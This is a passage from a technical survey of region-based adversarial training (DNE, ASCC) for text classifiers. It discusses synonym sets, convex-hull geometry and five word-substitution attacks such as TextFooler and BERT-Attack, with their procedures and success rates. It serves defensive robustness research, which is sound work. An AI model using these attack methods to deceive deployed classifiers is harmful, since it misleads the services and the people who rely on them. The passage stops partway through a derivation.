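# Region-based adversarial training for text, and the effect of different synonym sets in training and attack

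## Word substitution attacks and how robustness to them is measured

Region-based adversarial training trains text classifiers to withstand word substitution attacks. In these attacks, someone replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms so that the classifier changes its answer but a human reader understands the text as before. The defence trains the classifier on points from a region of embedding space, the convex hull of the vectors for a word and its synonyms (all weighted averages of those vectors). Its two main versions are Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE, 2020) and Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC, 2021). Both need a list of synonyms before training starts, and the attacker also uses one. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of text defences, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that both versions protect a classifier far better when the attacker's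 list is the same as the one used in training.

### Text classifiers and word embeddings

A text classifier is a function $f$ that takes a text $x = w_1, \ldots, w_L$ of $L$ words and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It usually also gives a confidence score for each label. The first layer of a neural classifier turns each word into a word embedding, a vector that often has a few hundred coordinates. GloVe, a widely used collection of ready-made embeddings, gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts in a large body of text. Older classifiers pass such vectors to a convolutional or recurrent network (a CNN or an LSTM). BERT, a language model first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and then adjusted to a task, has its own embeddings.

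*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the sizes of three datasets that recur in the experiments. IMDB holds 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing. Each review is positive or negative, and the average length is a little over 200 words. AG News holds about 128,000 news items of about 43 words each, on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, holds 570,000 pairs of short sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

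### The parts of an attack

An attacker starts from a text $x$ with true label $y$ and looks for an altered text $x'$ that is close to $x$ in meaning but has $f(x') \neq y$. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) splits the attack into a source of replacements, a search and a set of constraints. For word substitution, the source is a synonym set $S_w$, the words the attacker allows as replacements for $w$. The search picks which words to replace and which replacements to try. The constraints reject altered texts that read badly or have drifted in meaning. In most of this work the attacker has only black-box access, so they can send texts to the classifier and see its labels and scores, but cannot look inside it.

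TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the score for the correct label drops. It skips function words such as "the". Starting with the most influential word, it finds candidate replacements, discards those with a different part of speech, and puts each remaining candidate into the sentence. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the old and new sentences into vectors, and the attack drops any candidate for which the two vectors are too dissimilar. If any remaining candidates flip the label, the attack takes the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and goes on to the next word. In one example, the target was an LSTM and the input came from a collection of one-sentence film reviews: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged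 from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Changing these three of the twelve words flipped the LSTM's label, although a person still reads the review as negative.

Attackers cannot try every combination of replacements. If each of $L$ words has $K$ replacements, there are $(K+1)^L$ versions of the text, or about 3.5 billion for ten words with eight replacements each. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted a median of $10^{31}$ possible versions per IMDB review. Attackers therefore rely on heuristics, and the choice of heuristic affects the results a good deal. BERT classified 12.5% of attacked AG News items correctly when Jin and colleagues picked words by rank, and 80.8% when they picked words at random while changing the same share of the text.

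Loose constraints also make an attack look stronger. Without the sentence-similarity check, BERT's accuracy on attacked one-sentence reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, but the replacements got worse. In one review, the attack changed "place" in "melrose place" to "mise", while with the check it had chosen "spot". So some of the classifier's extra errors were on sentences whose meaning had changed.

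### Where synonym sets come from

The easiest way to build a synonym set is to take a word's nearest neighbours in embedding space, but with raw GloVe vectors these can include antonyms. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", two of which mean the opposite. This happens because GloVe learns from the contexts in which words appear, and "expensive" and "inexpensive" appear in nearly the same ones. Replacing a word with its antonym can change the true label of a text, in which case the classifier's prediction should change too.

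Counter-fitting is a repair for this. It starts from existing vectors $v_i$ and computes new ones $v'_i$ that minimise a weighted sum of three penalties, where $d$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

- $\sum_{(u,w) \in \text{Ant}} \max(0,\ 1 - d(v'_u, v'_w))$, over known antonym pairs, which pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at least at right angles;
- $\sum_{(u,w) \in \text{Syn}} \max(0,\ d(v'_u, v'_w))$, over known synonym pairs, which pulls synonyms together;
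- $\sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \max(0,\ d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j))$, which keeps each word close to its original neighbours $N(i)$, so that the information in the old vectors survives.

Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three penalties equal weight. They took synonym and antonym pairs from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and further antonyms from WordNet, a hand-made thesaurus. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", with no antonyms left among them. Counter-fitting also raised GloVe's rank correlation with human judgements from 0.41 to 0.58 on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning.

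Only three of the five words appear on both lists for "expensive", although both lists started from the same GloVe vectors. A defender who trains on the raw list does not cover "pricy" or "afford", and trains partly on "cheaper", which an attacker with the counter-fitted list will not use.

Counter-fitted lists can pair words that are related but not synonymous, such as "afford" and "expensive". Small differences in meaning also add up along a chain of neighbours. When Jia and colleagues linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its counter-fitted neighbours, those words to their own neighbours, and so on, one group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A group this broad rules out what would otherwise be the simplest defence, giving all linked words the same vector.

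An attacker can also take synonyms from WordNet, which lists the senses of a word separately. But neither a thesaurus nor a list of neighbours identifies the sense a word has in a given sentence. Jin and colleagues report that their attack, which uses counter-fitted neighbours, changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money".

A masked language model such as BERT takes the sentence into account, because it predicts which words fit a given position. But a word can fit the position and still change the meaning. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that "I like the dog" is as fluent as "I like the cat". The attack therefore leaves the original word visible to the model when generating replacements. For sentiment tasks, it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, since BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms.

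### Five attacks

**The Genetic attack** comes from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). To replace a word, it considers up to eight nearest neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted GloVe space, and uses a language model to discard those that fit the context poorly. It keeps a population of 60 altered texts and recombines the more successful ones for up to 20 rounds. On IMDB, it changed an LSTM's prediction for 97% of the reviews the model had classified correctly.

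*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces **PWWS**, an attack that takes candidate replacements from WordNet. It selects replacements greedily, based on how much each one changes the predicted probability and how much the prediction depends on the word being replaced.

**TextFooler**, the attack from the worked example, considers up to 50 substitutes for each word, drawn from its nearest neighbours in counter-fitted space with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This is a much longer list than the Genetic attack's. It cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

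**TextBugger** combines misspellings with word substitutions drawn from nearby words in an embedding space such as GloVe. *TextBugger* (2018) describes one version for attackers who can see inside the model and another for those who cannot, and reports successful attacks on commercial text services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon.

**BERT-Attack** ranks words by masking them one at a time, then takes replacement candidates from BERT's most probable predictions at each position. On IMDB, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.4% with an average of 454 queries per review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler. The Genetic attack used 6,493 queries and reduced accuracy to 45.7%, a figure based on only 50 reviews.

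An attack's name does not identify the synonym set used in an experiment, because a tester can keep the attack's search method and change its synonym list. Li and colleagues, for example, ran PWWS in their benchmark comparison with neighbours in word-vector space instead of WordNet synonyms. Defenders have long used the Genetic attack's list. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) follow earlier defence papers in defining a word's synonyms as at most eight counter-fitted neighbours within distance 0.5, and they use this definition for both the defence and the attack.

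Researchers are still building attacks of this type. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) combines BERT-Attack-style mutations with a genetic search that uses GloVe to measure similarity.

### Four measures of robustness

Tests of a defence usually report some or all of four numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attacker tries to change the prediction. The attack success rate is the share of successful attacks among texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The query count is the average number of times the attacker queries the model per text, and a higher count means the attack takes more work.

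Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test texts correctly. An attacker works on those 90, flips 60 of them, and sends 27,000 queries in doing so. Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 30%, the success rate is 60/90 or about 67%, and the query count is 300. On any one sample of texts,

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}).$$

A defence can therefore lower the attack's success rate but gain little accuracy under attack if it also makes the model less accurate on unaltered text.

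Li and colleagues tested an undefended BERT classifier on AG News. Its clean accuracy was 94.5%, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 19.1%, with an attack success rate of 79.6% and a query count of 317. (Multiplying the clean accuracy by the attack's failure rate gives 19.3%, because the clean accuracy was measured on the whole test set and the other figures on a sample of 1,000 texts.) The classifier's accuracy was 23.5% under TextBugger and 27.2% under BERT-Attack. Jin and colleagues had earlier measured 12.5% for BERT under TextFooler on the same dataset, with no cap on the share of words the attack could change. Accuracies under attack are comparable only when the attack, its limits and its synonym set are the same.

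Accuracy under attack can also overestimate robustness, because a heuristic search may miss substitutions that would succeed. It is therefore an upper bound on the share of texts for which the model withstands every allowed substitution.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training tries to make a model robust by showing it hard cases during training. Let $B(x)$ be the set of all texts that an attacker can make from $x$ by replacing each word $w_i$ with a member of $S_{w_i}$, where $S_{w_i}$ includes $w_i$ itself. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the training loss, $\theta$ the weights of the model and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of the data. The aim is

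$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y)\ \right].$$

The inner maximization finds the altered text on which the model does worst, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the model does better on that text. The inner problem is hard for text because it ranges over roughly $10^{31}$ versions of a typical IMDB review, and training would have to solve it again at every step.

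A substitute that takes less computation is to run an attack once and add the resulting texts to the training data. Alzantot and colleagues tried this with 1,000 adversarial IMDB reviews. The retrained model classified nearly all of those reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set. Jin and colleagues did somewhat better with adversarial examples from TextFooler, but BERT's accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7% on one-sentence reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

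Researchers who work on images solve the inner problem by using the gradient of the loss to adjust each pixel slightly. Words are discrete and cannot be adjusted this way, but their embeddings can, so several defences replace $B(x)$ with a continuous region of embedding space. Norm-bounded adversarial training lets the embeddings of a text move in any direction up to a fixed distance, and needs no synonym set. Region-based adversarial training keeps each word's vector within the convex hull of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, so the defender's choice of $S_w$ determines which points the model can train on.

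## How the training region is built, and which substitutions it leaves out

During training, defenders have mainly searched for hard cases in three kinds of region: a ball around each word's vector, an axis-aligned box, and the convex hull. They build both the box and the hull from a synonym set, so an attacker with a different set may pick a word outside either region.

### Ball, box and convex hull

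Let $v(w)$ be the embedding of a word $w$, with $d$ coordinates, and $S_w$ its synonym set as before.

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) brought the ball to text classification. In its word-level form, training replaces $v(w)$ with

$$\hat v = v(w) + r, \qquad \|r\|_2 \leq \epsilon,$$

where the defender picks the radius $\epsilon$ and the training procedure looks for a harmful shift $r$. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) describes this form alongside a sentence-level one, in which a single ball of radius $\epsilon$ covers the vectors of all the words joined end to end. The difference is large for long texts. In a news item of 43 words, word-level balls allow a total shift of up to $\sqrt{43}\,\epsilon$, or about $6.6\,\epsilon$.

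If the radius $\epsilon$ is fixed, a model could learn embeddings with norms so large that a shift of that size hardly matters. The 2016 method prevents this by normalising the embeddings before shifting them.

The box comes from work on certified defences, which need a shape whose bounds are easy to carry through the layers of a network. Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate $j$ over the synonym set:

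$$\ell_j = \min_{u \in S_w} v(u)_j, \qquad h_j = \max_{u \in S_w} v(u)_j.$$

The box is the set of all points $z$ with $\ell_j \leq z_j \leq h_j$ for every $j$. How tightly it fits depends on how the vectors lie relative to the axes. For example, if a word is at $(0,0)$ and its only synonym is at $(2,2)$, the box is a square of area 4. If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees, both points lie on one axis and the box shrinks to the line segment between them. Jia and colleagues therefore pass 300-dimensional GloVe vectors through a learned layer and draw the box around the output. In a CNN that they trained for robustness on IMDB, this layer gave a narrower box than the raw vectors for 78.2% of the words with neighbours, after adjusting for the spread of each coordinate, compared with 54.5% under ordinary training.

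The hull consists of all weighted averages of the listed vectors:

$$\operatorname{conv}(S_w) = \Big\{ \sum_{u \in S_w} \beta_u\, v(u) \ :\ \beta_u \geq 0,\ \sum_{u \in S_w} \beta_u = 1 \Big\}.$$

DNE, introduced in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), uses this formula. So does ASCC, introduced in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Luu and colleagues, 2021), but the two methods set the weights $\beta_u$ differently. A later method, in *Less is More* (2023), also uses the formula but adjusts the weights according to word frequency instead of the gradient of the loss.

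The hull grows with the embedding vectors, so lengthening them does not make the training ineffective, as it would with a ball of fixed radius. The model can make the hull smaller relative to the rest of the space only by moving the listed synonyms closer together, which is the defender's goal for those words.

### Three criteria for a good region

Dong and colleagues compare the shapes on three criteria. The region should be inclusive, meaning it contains the vector of every allowed substitution. It should also be exclusive, meaning as small as possible while still inclusive, because needlessly difficult points can keep a model from learning useful information. Finally, it should be easy to optimise over, so they want a continuous, convex region in which gradients can guide the search for a bad case.

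All three shapes meet the last criterion, so the choice depends on the other two. A small ball misses some synonyms. A ball large enough to reach the furthest synonym extends equally far in every direction, including those where the word has no synonyms. The box contains every listed synonym, but Dong and colleagues point out that the unnecessary space inside it can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. The hull is by definition the smallest convex set that contains all the listed vectors.

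A simple calculation (an illustration, not a published finding) shows how much the regions can differ in volume. Suppose a word has eight synonyms, each at distance $s$ from it along a different axis. Within those eight dimensions, the box has volume $s^8$ and the hull has volume $s^8/8!$, which is 40,320 times smaller. The ball of radius $s$ around the word has a volume of about $4.06\,s^8$, roughly 164,000 times that of the hull.

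Dong and colleagues call the hull the theoretical optimum on these grounds. The argument is sound for a given synonym set, but it depends on that set being correct. Any genuine synonym the defender left out counts as unnecessary space, and a tighter region is more likely to exclude it. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* uses the list of Alzantot and colleagues to allow a fair comparison with earlier defences, and leaves building synonym sets to future work.

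### The assumption that every point keeps the meaning

Region-based training gives every point in the hull the label of the original text. These labels are correct only if a mixture of synonyms keeps the meaning of the original word. Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume that any perturbation within the hull leaves the meaning unchanged.

The assumption is hard to test directly because a reader cannot judge the meaning of a vector that corresponds to no word. A hull around nine words contains infinitely many points, and normally only the nine corners are words. Dong and colleagues accept that a point with more than one nonzero weight very probably matches no real substitution. Such points are also not always close to a word. If nine vectors are all at distance 1 from each other, their average is 0.67 away from each.

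Ball-based training has the same problem. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes that the shifted embeddings typically no longer correspond to words, and *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts the shifts to directions towards existing words. DNE and ASCC can both favour points close to a real word, DNE by how it samples weights and ASCC by penalising mixing.

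A hull that contained unrelated words would be a more serious problem, since training would attach the wrong label to them. Research on language models offers some indirect evidence about how often this might happen. Many such models score each word $t$ in the vocabulary by the dot product $h \cdot v_t$, where $h$ is a vector that represents the context, and predict the word with the highest score. If $v_t$ lies in the hull of other words' vectors, then

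$$h \cdot v_t = \sum_i \beta_i\, (h \cdot v_i) \leq \max_i\, (h \cdot v_i),$$

so $t$ can never beat all the other words, whatever the context. A word that the model can rank first must therefore lie outside the hull of the others.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, looked for words inside the hull of the whole vocabulary in small recurrent language models. In one type of model, they counted 6,155 such words with 50-dimensional vectors and 2,064 with 200-dimensional ones. These counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the detection method was approximate and the researchers set its threshold for each model so that at least 1,000 words would be classified as inside.

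In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact test for tokens (words or word fragments) that a model can never rank first. They found none in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and some in 13 of 143 translation models. Nearly all of these tokens were rare fragments or stray symbols. The result applies most directly to the geometry of models that add no separate constant, or bias, to each token's score, because a bias can let a token inside the hull rank first. Grivas and colleagues tested four such translation models, which had 1,024-dimensional vectors, and found no token inside the hull of the others.

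A word outside the hull of the entire vocabulary is also outside the hull of any nine words. A hull built from a short synonym set is therefore unlikely to contain an unrelated word. However, none of these tests used the embeddings of a classifier trained with DNE or ASCC.

The assumption depends on the quality of the synonym list as well as on the geometry, because a listed word at a corner may not fit the sentence. Jia and colleagues print a review altered with their version of the Alzantot list, in which "some of the worst writing" becomes "some of the toughest writing" and "you just can't get past" becomes "you only can't get last". When a listed word does not fit, a mixture that gives it a large weight is unlikely to fit either.

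### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a word has the vector $(0,0)$ and the defender lists two synonyms, at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The hull is the triangle with these three corners and has area 2. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, for instance, give the point $(0.5, 0.5)$. The box is the square from $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$ and has area 4.

Suppose the attacker has two words that the defender did not list, at $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(3,0)$. A point with nonnegative coordinates lies in the triangular hull only if its coordinates sum to at most 2. Both words have coordinates that sum to 3, so both lie outside the hull. The first is inside the box, because neither coordinate exceeds 2, but the second is outside. The coordinates are invented for illustration.

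| Region | Area | Contains both listed synonyms | Contains $(1.5,1.5)$ | Contains $(3,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 2 | yes | no | no |
| Box | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Ball, radius 1 | 3.1 | no | no | no |
| Ball, radius 2 | 12.6 | yes | no | no |
| Ball, radius 3 | 28.3 | yes | yes | yes |

In this example, the exclusive region protects least against unlisted words. The box happens to include one of them, in a corner where the defender has no synonym. Only the ball of radius 3 contains both unlisted words, but its area is 14 times that of the hull, and it extends to $(-3,0)$, where there might be an antonym.

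### Why two dimensions mislead

With 300-dimensional vectors, an unlisted synonym has almost no chance of landing inside the region. The chance looks much higher in a two-dimensional picture, especially if the defender's list is long.

A word and one synonym span a line, and each further synonym adds at most one dimension. A word and eight synonyms therefore span at most eight dimensions, and their hull lies within that flat slice of the 300-dimensional space. An unlisted word can be in the hull only if its vector lies exactly in this slice, which has zero probability for a vector drawn from any continuous distribution over the full space. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes more generally that when a space has more dimensions than a dataset has points, a new point will almost never lie in the dataset's hull.

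Adding more synonyms does not make the hull cover much more of the space. DNE also trains on synonyms of synonyms, which could bring the total to $1 + 8 + 64 = 73$ vectors, but their hull has at most 72 dimensions. Even a list longer than the number of dimensions would leave most of the space uncovered. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, a new point almost never falls in the hull of the earlier ones unless their number exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. For $d = 300$ this is about $5 \times 10^{42}$, which is only a guide to scale because the theorem concerns the limit of large $d$.

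Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in the internal vectors of a trained image network. When they kept ten randomly chosen coordinates out of 512, between 90% and 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With thirty coordinates, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for two datasets of photographs. Yet these hulls were built from at least 50,000 training images, while a typical synonym set has nine words.

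According to their experiments with artificial data, the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data. If word vectors lay exactly in a subspace of a few dimensions, a hull of nine words could contain other words. Word vectors that only lie close to such a subspace would still be outside the hull, though perhaps not by much.

Balestriero and colleagues also warn against judging from a two-dimensional plot whether a point lies inside a hull. They took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and applied eight common methods for plotting such data in two dimensions. The resulting plots made many corners appear to be surrounded by others. Zhou and colleagues and Dong and colleagues illustrate their regions in two dimensions, which makes coverage look better than it is.

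The box is harder to dismiss because it usually has width in all 300 coordinates. A simple model gives an estimate. Suppose the word, its eight listed synonyms and one unlisted synonym have vectors that come independently from the same distribution, and that the coordinates are also independent. In any one coordinate, each of the ten words is equally likely to have the largest value, and likewise the smallest. The unlisted word falls outside the range of the other nine if it has one of these extreme values, which happens with probability $2/10$. It lies in the box only if it avoids this in every coordinate:

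$$P(\text{inside the box}) = 0.8^{300} \approx 10^{-29}.$$

On average, the unlisted word would be out of range in 60 of the 300 coordinates. The result is the same even if all ten words are close together, because the calculation uses only the order of the values.

This calculation is only an illustration. Real coordinates are correlated, which raises the probability. If the vectors varied independently in only thirty coordinates, and the others added no further restriction, the probability would be $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.1%. With ten it would be about 11%. The calculation also doesn't apply to the box Jia and colleagues use after their learned layer, which training reshapes to fit the listed words. But for raw 300-dimensional vectors, the box's advantage in the flat example nearly disappears.

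By the same reasoning, the box would contain few words beyond those on the list, because the space is high-dimensional. This casts some doubt on Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that the box may contain irrelevant words, and that these lower clean accuracy. The size of the box may still lower accuracy, since the model has to give the right answer throughout a large volume of points that no text can produce.

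### Protection outside the region

A word outside the training region can still receive the right label. Balestriero and colleagues stress that nearly all test images lie outside the hull of the training images, yet image classifiers do well on them. A word's distance from the region may be more informative than whether it lies inside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares ordinary test images with images whose pixels have been shuffled. Both kinds lie outside the hull of their training sets, but the ordinary images are much closer to it.

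Robustness to an unlisted synonym therefore depends on whether the model's prediction stays the same between the nearest point of the region and the attacker's word. Let $m$ be the margin at that nearest point, which is the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any other label. If the margin falls by at most $K$ for each unit of distance, the prediction is certain to hold for any word within distance $m/K$ of that point. In the two-dimensional example, the word at $(1.5,1.5)$ is 0.71 away from the triangle and the word at $(3,0)$ is 1 away. With $m = 0.9$ and $K = 1$, $m/K$ is 0.9, so the prediction holds for the first word but might change for the second.

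Substituting more words can move a text further outside the training region. If an attacker replaces four words, each with a word whose vector lies 0.71 outside the original word's region, the text's concatenated word vectors lie $\sqrt{4} \times 0.71 \approx 1.4$ outside the combined region. A model that withstands any one of these substitutions can still fail when the attacker makes all four.

The hull does bring training points somewhat closer to an unlisted synonym. Suppose that the original word, its eight listed synonyms and the attacker's word are all at distance 1 from each other, which is roughly what independent coordinates would produce. The point of the hull nearest to the attacker's word is then the average of the nine listed vectors, at a distance of 0.75, compared with 1 for ordinary training on the original word alone. If the synonyms and the attacker's word instead all lay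 in perpendicular directions from the original word, the nearest point of the hull would be the original word itself, and the region would not reduce the distance.

Neither calculation accounts for how training changes the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues point out that training on mixtures updates the vectors of all the listed synonyms together. An unlisted word is left out of this update. It may still move with the group if it appears in another word's synonym set, or it may stay behind while the group moves away. Region-based training has no term that controls which happens, so only tests with unlisted words can show how much protection carries over.

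### How much of a longer list a short list can cover

The defender's list in DNE and ASCC has at most eight synonyms per word, while TextFooler considers up to 50. Even if all eight of the defender's words are also on the attacker's list, the defender covers

$$\frac{8}{50} = 16\%$$

of the possible replacements for that word. The other 42 are outside the list and, by the geometric argument, almost certainly outside the hull.

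The share of versions that the defender's lists cover falls quickly as the attacker changes more words. If the attacker has 50 replacements for each of ten words, the lists cover $9^{10}$ of the $51^{10}$ possible versions of a text, or about 3 in 100 million. This overstates the defender's practical disadvantage, because attackers try to change few words and many of the uncovered versions would not fool the model.

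Many words have fewer than eight synonyms in the defender's set, or none. Jia and colleagues found no neighbours for 24,389 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary. The hull of a word with no neighbours is a single point, so region-based training treats it as ordinary training does. An attacker who uses a looser distance limit or a different source, such as a masked language model, may still find replacements for it.

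The 16% is an upper bound for a full list of 50, calculated from list lengths rather than from measured overlap. TextFooler's checks on grammar and meaning shorten the attacker's list. If they removed 40 candidates and kept all eight that the defender had listed, coverage would rise to 80%, but it would stay at 16% if they removed listed and unlisted words at the same rate.

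## Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, step by step

DNE trains a classifier on mixtures of synonyms and mixes synonyms again for each prediction. The method first appeared in a 2020 preprint. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) published a revised version, *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, with some different settings and results.

DNE has a base classifier $f$, which is an ordinary network such as a CNN, an LSTM or BERT. Around it sits a smoothed classifier $g$, which runs $f$ on random variants $\hat x$ of the input and returns the most probable label:

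$$g(x) = \arg\max_y\ P\big(f(\hat x) = y\big).$$

DNE estimates this probability from $k = 16$ variants because it cannot be calculated exactly. Training has to make $f$ reliable on such variants, including variants of text that an attacker has already altered.

### The synonym set

Zhou et al. use the setup of Jia et al., who adapted the eight-neighbour lists of Alzantot et al. In the original Genetic attack, the attacker could replace the same word several times, each time looking up the neighbours of the latest replacement, so the meaning could drift. Jia et al. allow one replacement per position, taken from the original word's list. They also apply the language-model filter only at test time. During training, they allow all of a word's neighbours, so the classifier doesn't specialise to one language model's scores.

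The counter-fitted vectors serve only to make the synonym lists. The corners of the hull are the classifier's own word embeddings, which start as 300-dimensional GloVe vectors in the CNN and LSTM models and change during training. As they change, the hull moves and changes shape, but its corners always belong to the same words.

### Sampling a virtual sentence

For each word in a text, DNE draws weights $\beta_1, \ldots, \beta_m$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. The distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_j$ for each of the $m$ words in the synonym set, and the expected weight of word $j$ is $\alpha_j / \sum_i \alpha_i$. A standard way to draw the weights is to sample one number per word from a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha_j$ and divide each number by the sum of them all.

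The size of $\alpha$ determines how thoroughly the words mix. According to the preprint by Zhou and colleagues, at $\alpha = 0$ one word gets all the weight, as in ordinary substitution, and at $\alpha = \infty$ every draw is the plain average of all the vectors. For a word with three synonyms and equal parameters, each of the four weights averages 0.25. Its standard deviation is 0.37 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.19 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.07 at $\alpha = 10$, compared with 0.43 for ordinary substitution. At $\alpha = 1$, all combinations of weights are equally likely.

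DNE then replaces the word's embedding with the weighted average $\sum_j \beta_j v_j$. Doing this for every word produces a virtual sentence, a sequence of vectors that the network takes as input.

### Why DNE adds synonyms of synonyms

At prediction time, $g$ samples around the words in its input. If an attacker has replaced "expensive" with "costly", the classifier doesn't have access to the original word, so it samples from the hull of "costly" and its synonyms. Some of those synonyms may be missing from the list for "expensive", so training only on the hull of "expensive" would not cover mixtures that contain them.

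One such word is enough to cause a mismatch. A Dirichlet draw gives every word some weight, and in 300 dimensions, any mixture that includes the extra word almost certainly lies outside the hull of "expensive". Nearly all the variants that $g$ samples after the attack would therefore lie outside the training region, even though the attacker used only a listed synonym.

Zhou and colleagues solve this by training on a larger hull. Write $C(x_i)$ for the hull of the word $x_i$ and its synonyms. The larger hull adds the synonyms of each synonym, which they call two-hop neighbours:

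$$B(x_i) = \operatorname{conv}\Big( \bigcup_{x_j \in S(x_i)} S(x_j) \Big).$$

At prediction time, DNE samples only from the smaller hull $C$. If the attacker replaces $x_i$ with a listed synonym $x_j$, every synonym of $x_j$ is one of the points that span $B(x_i)$, so $C(x_j) \subseteq B(x_i)$. Training can therefore reach every point that $g$ might sample after the substitution.

A two-hop neighbour has often moved further from the original meaning. (The group containing both "good" and "bad" in the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues came from following such links without a limit.) DNE therefore gives these words less weight, with $\alpha = 1.0$ for the word and its direct synonyms and $\alpha = 0.5$ for the two-hop neighbours. However, there may be many more two-hop neighbours than direct synonyms. With eight direct synonyms and 64 distinct two-hop neighbours, the parameters sum to $9 \times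 1.0 + 64 \times 0.5 = 41$, including 32 from the two-hop neighbours. On average, they would make up 78% of the mixture, and the original word 2.4%. Real lists overlap, so the two-hop share is usually smaller, but the assumption that every mixture keeps the original meaning is less safe here than in the hull of direct synonyms.

The expansion may also help when the attacker uses a different list. TextFooler also draws its 50 candidates from counter-fitted neighbours, so the two-hop neighbours may include some that are missing from the defender's eight synonyms. The 16% ceiling calculated for eight synonyms against fifty is therefore too low for DNE's training region, by an amount that depends on how much the expanded set overlaps with TextFooler's candidates.

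An attacker can still pick a word $u$ that is on neither list. The classifier then samples from $C(u)$, a hull that may not lie inside $B(x_i)$. If $u$ shares some synonyms with the original word, each sample mixes familiar vectors with unfamiliar ones and may land closer to the training region than $u$ itself. This could partly protect against unlisted words, although that inference rests on the construction, not on the component tests.

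### The search for a harmful mixture

Random mixtures are often easy to classify, so DNE follows each draw with a gradient search for a harder one. It searches over the log-weights $\eta_j = \log \beta_j$. After each step, the softmax function turns them back into weights:

$$\beta_j = \frac{e^{\eta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\eta_i}}.$$

The new weights are positive and sum to 1 for any $\eta$, so the point stays inside the hull without further correction.

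The published update has a misprint. With $p(\tilde x, y)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of the virtual sentence $\tilde x$, and $\epsilon$ for the step size, it reads

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \epsilon \left\| \frac{\partial \log p(\tilde x, y)}{\partial \eta} \right\|_2.$$

A norm is a single number, so the formula subtracts the same amount from every log-weight. Softmax cancels a shift that all entries share, and the weights would stay exactly where they were. The preprint has the same formula. Zhou and colleagues describe a gradient-guided search, and most likely they meant the gradient divided by its norm:

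$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \epsilon\, \frac{q}{\|q\|_2}, \qquad q = \frac{\partial \log p(\tilde x, y)}{\partial \eta}.$$

An ordinary gradient step, $\eta \leftarrow \eta - \epsilon\, q$, is also possible.

Let $z = \sum_j \beta_j v_j$ be the current point for one word. The chain rule gives

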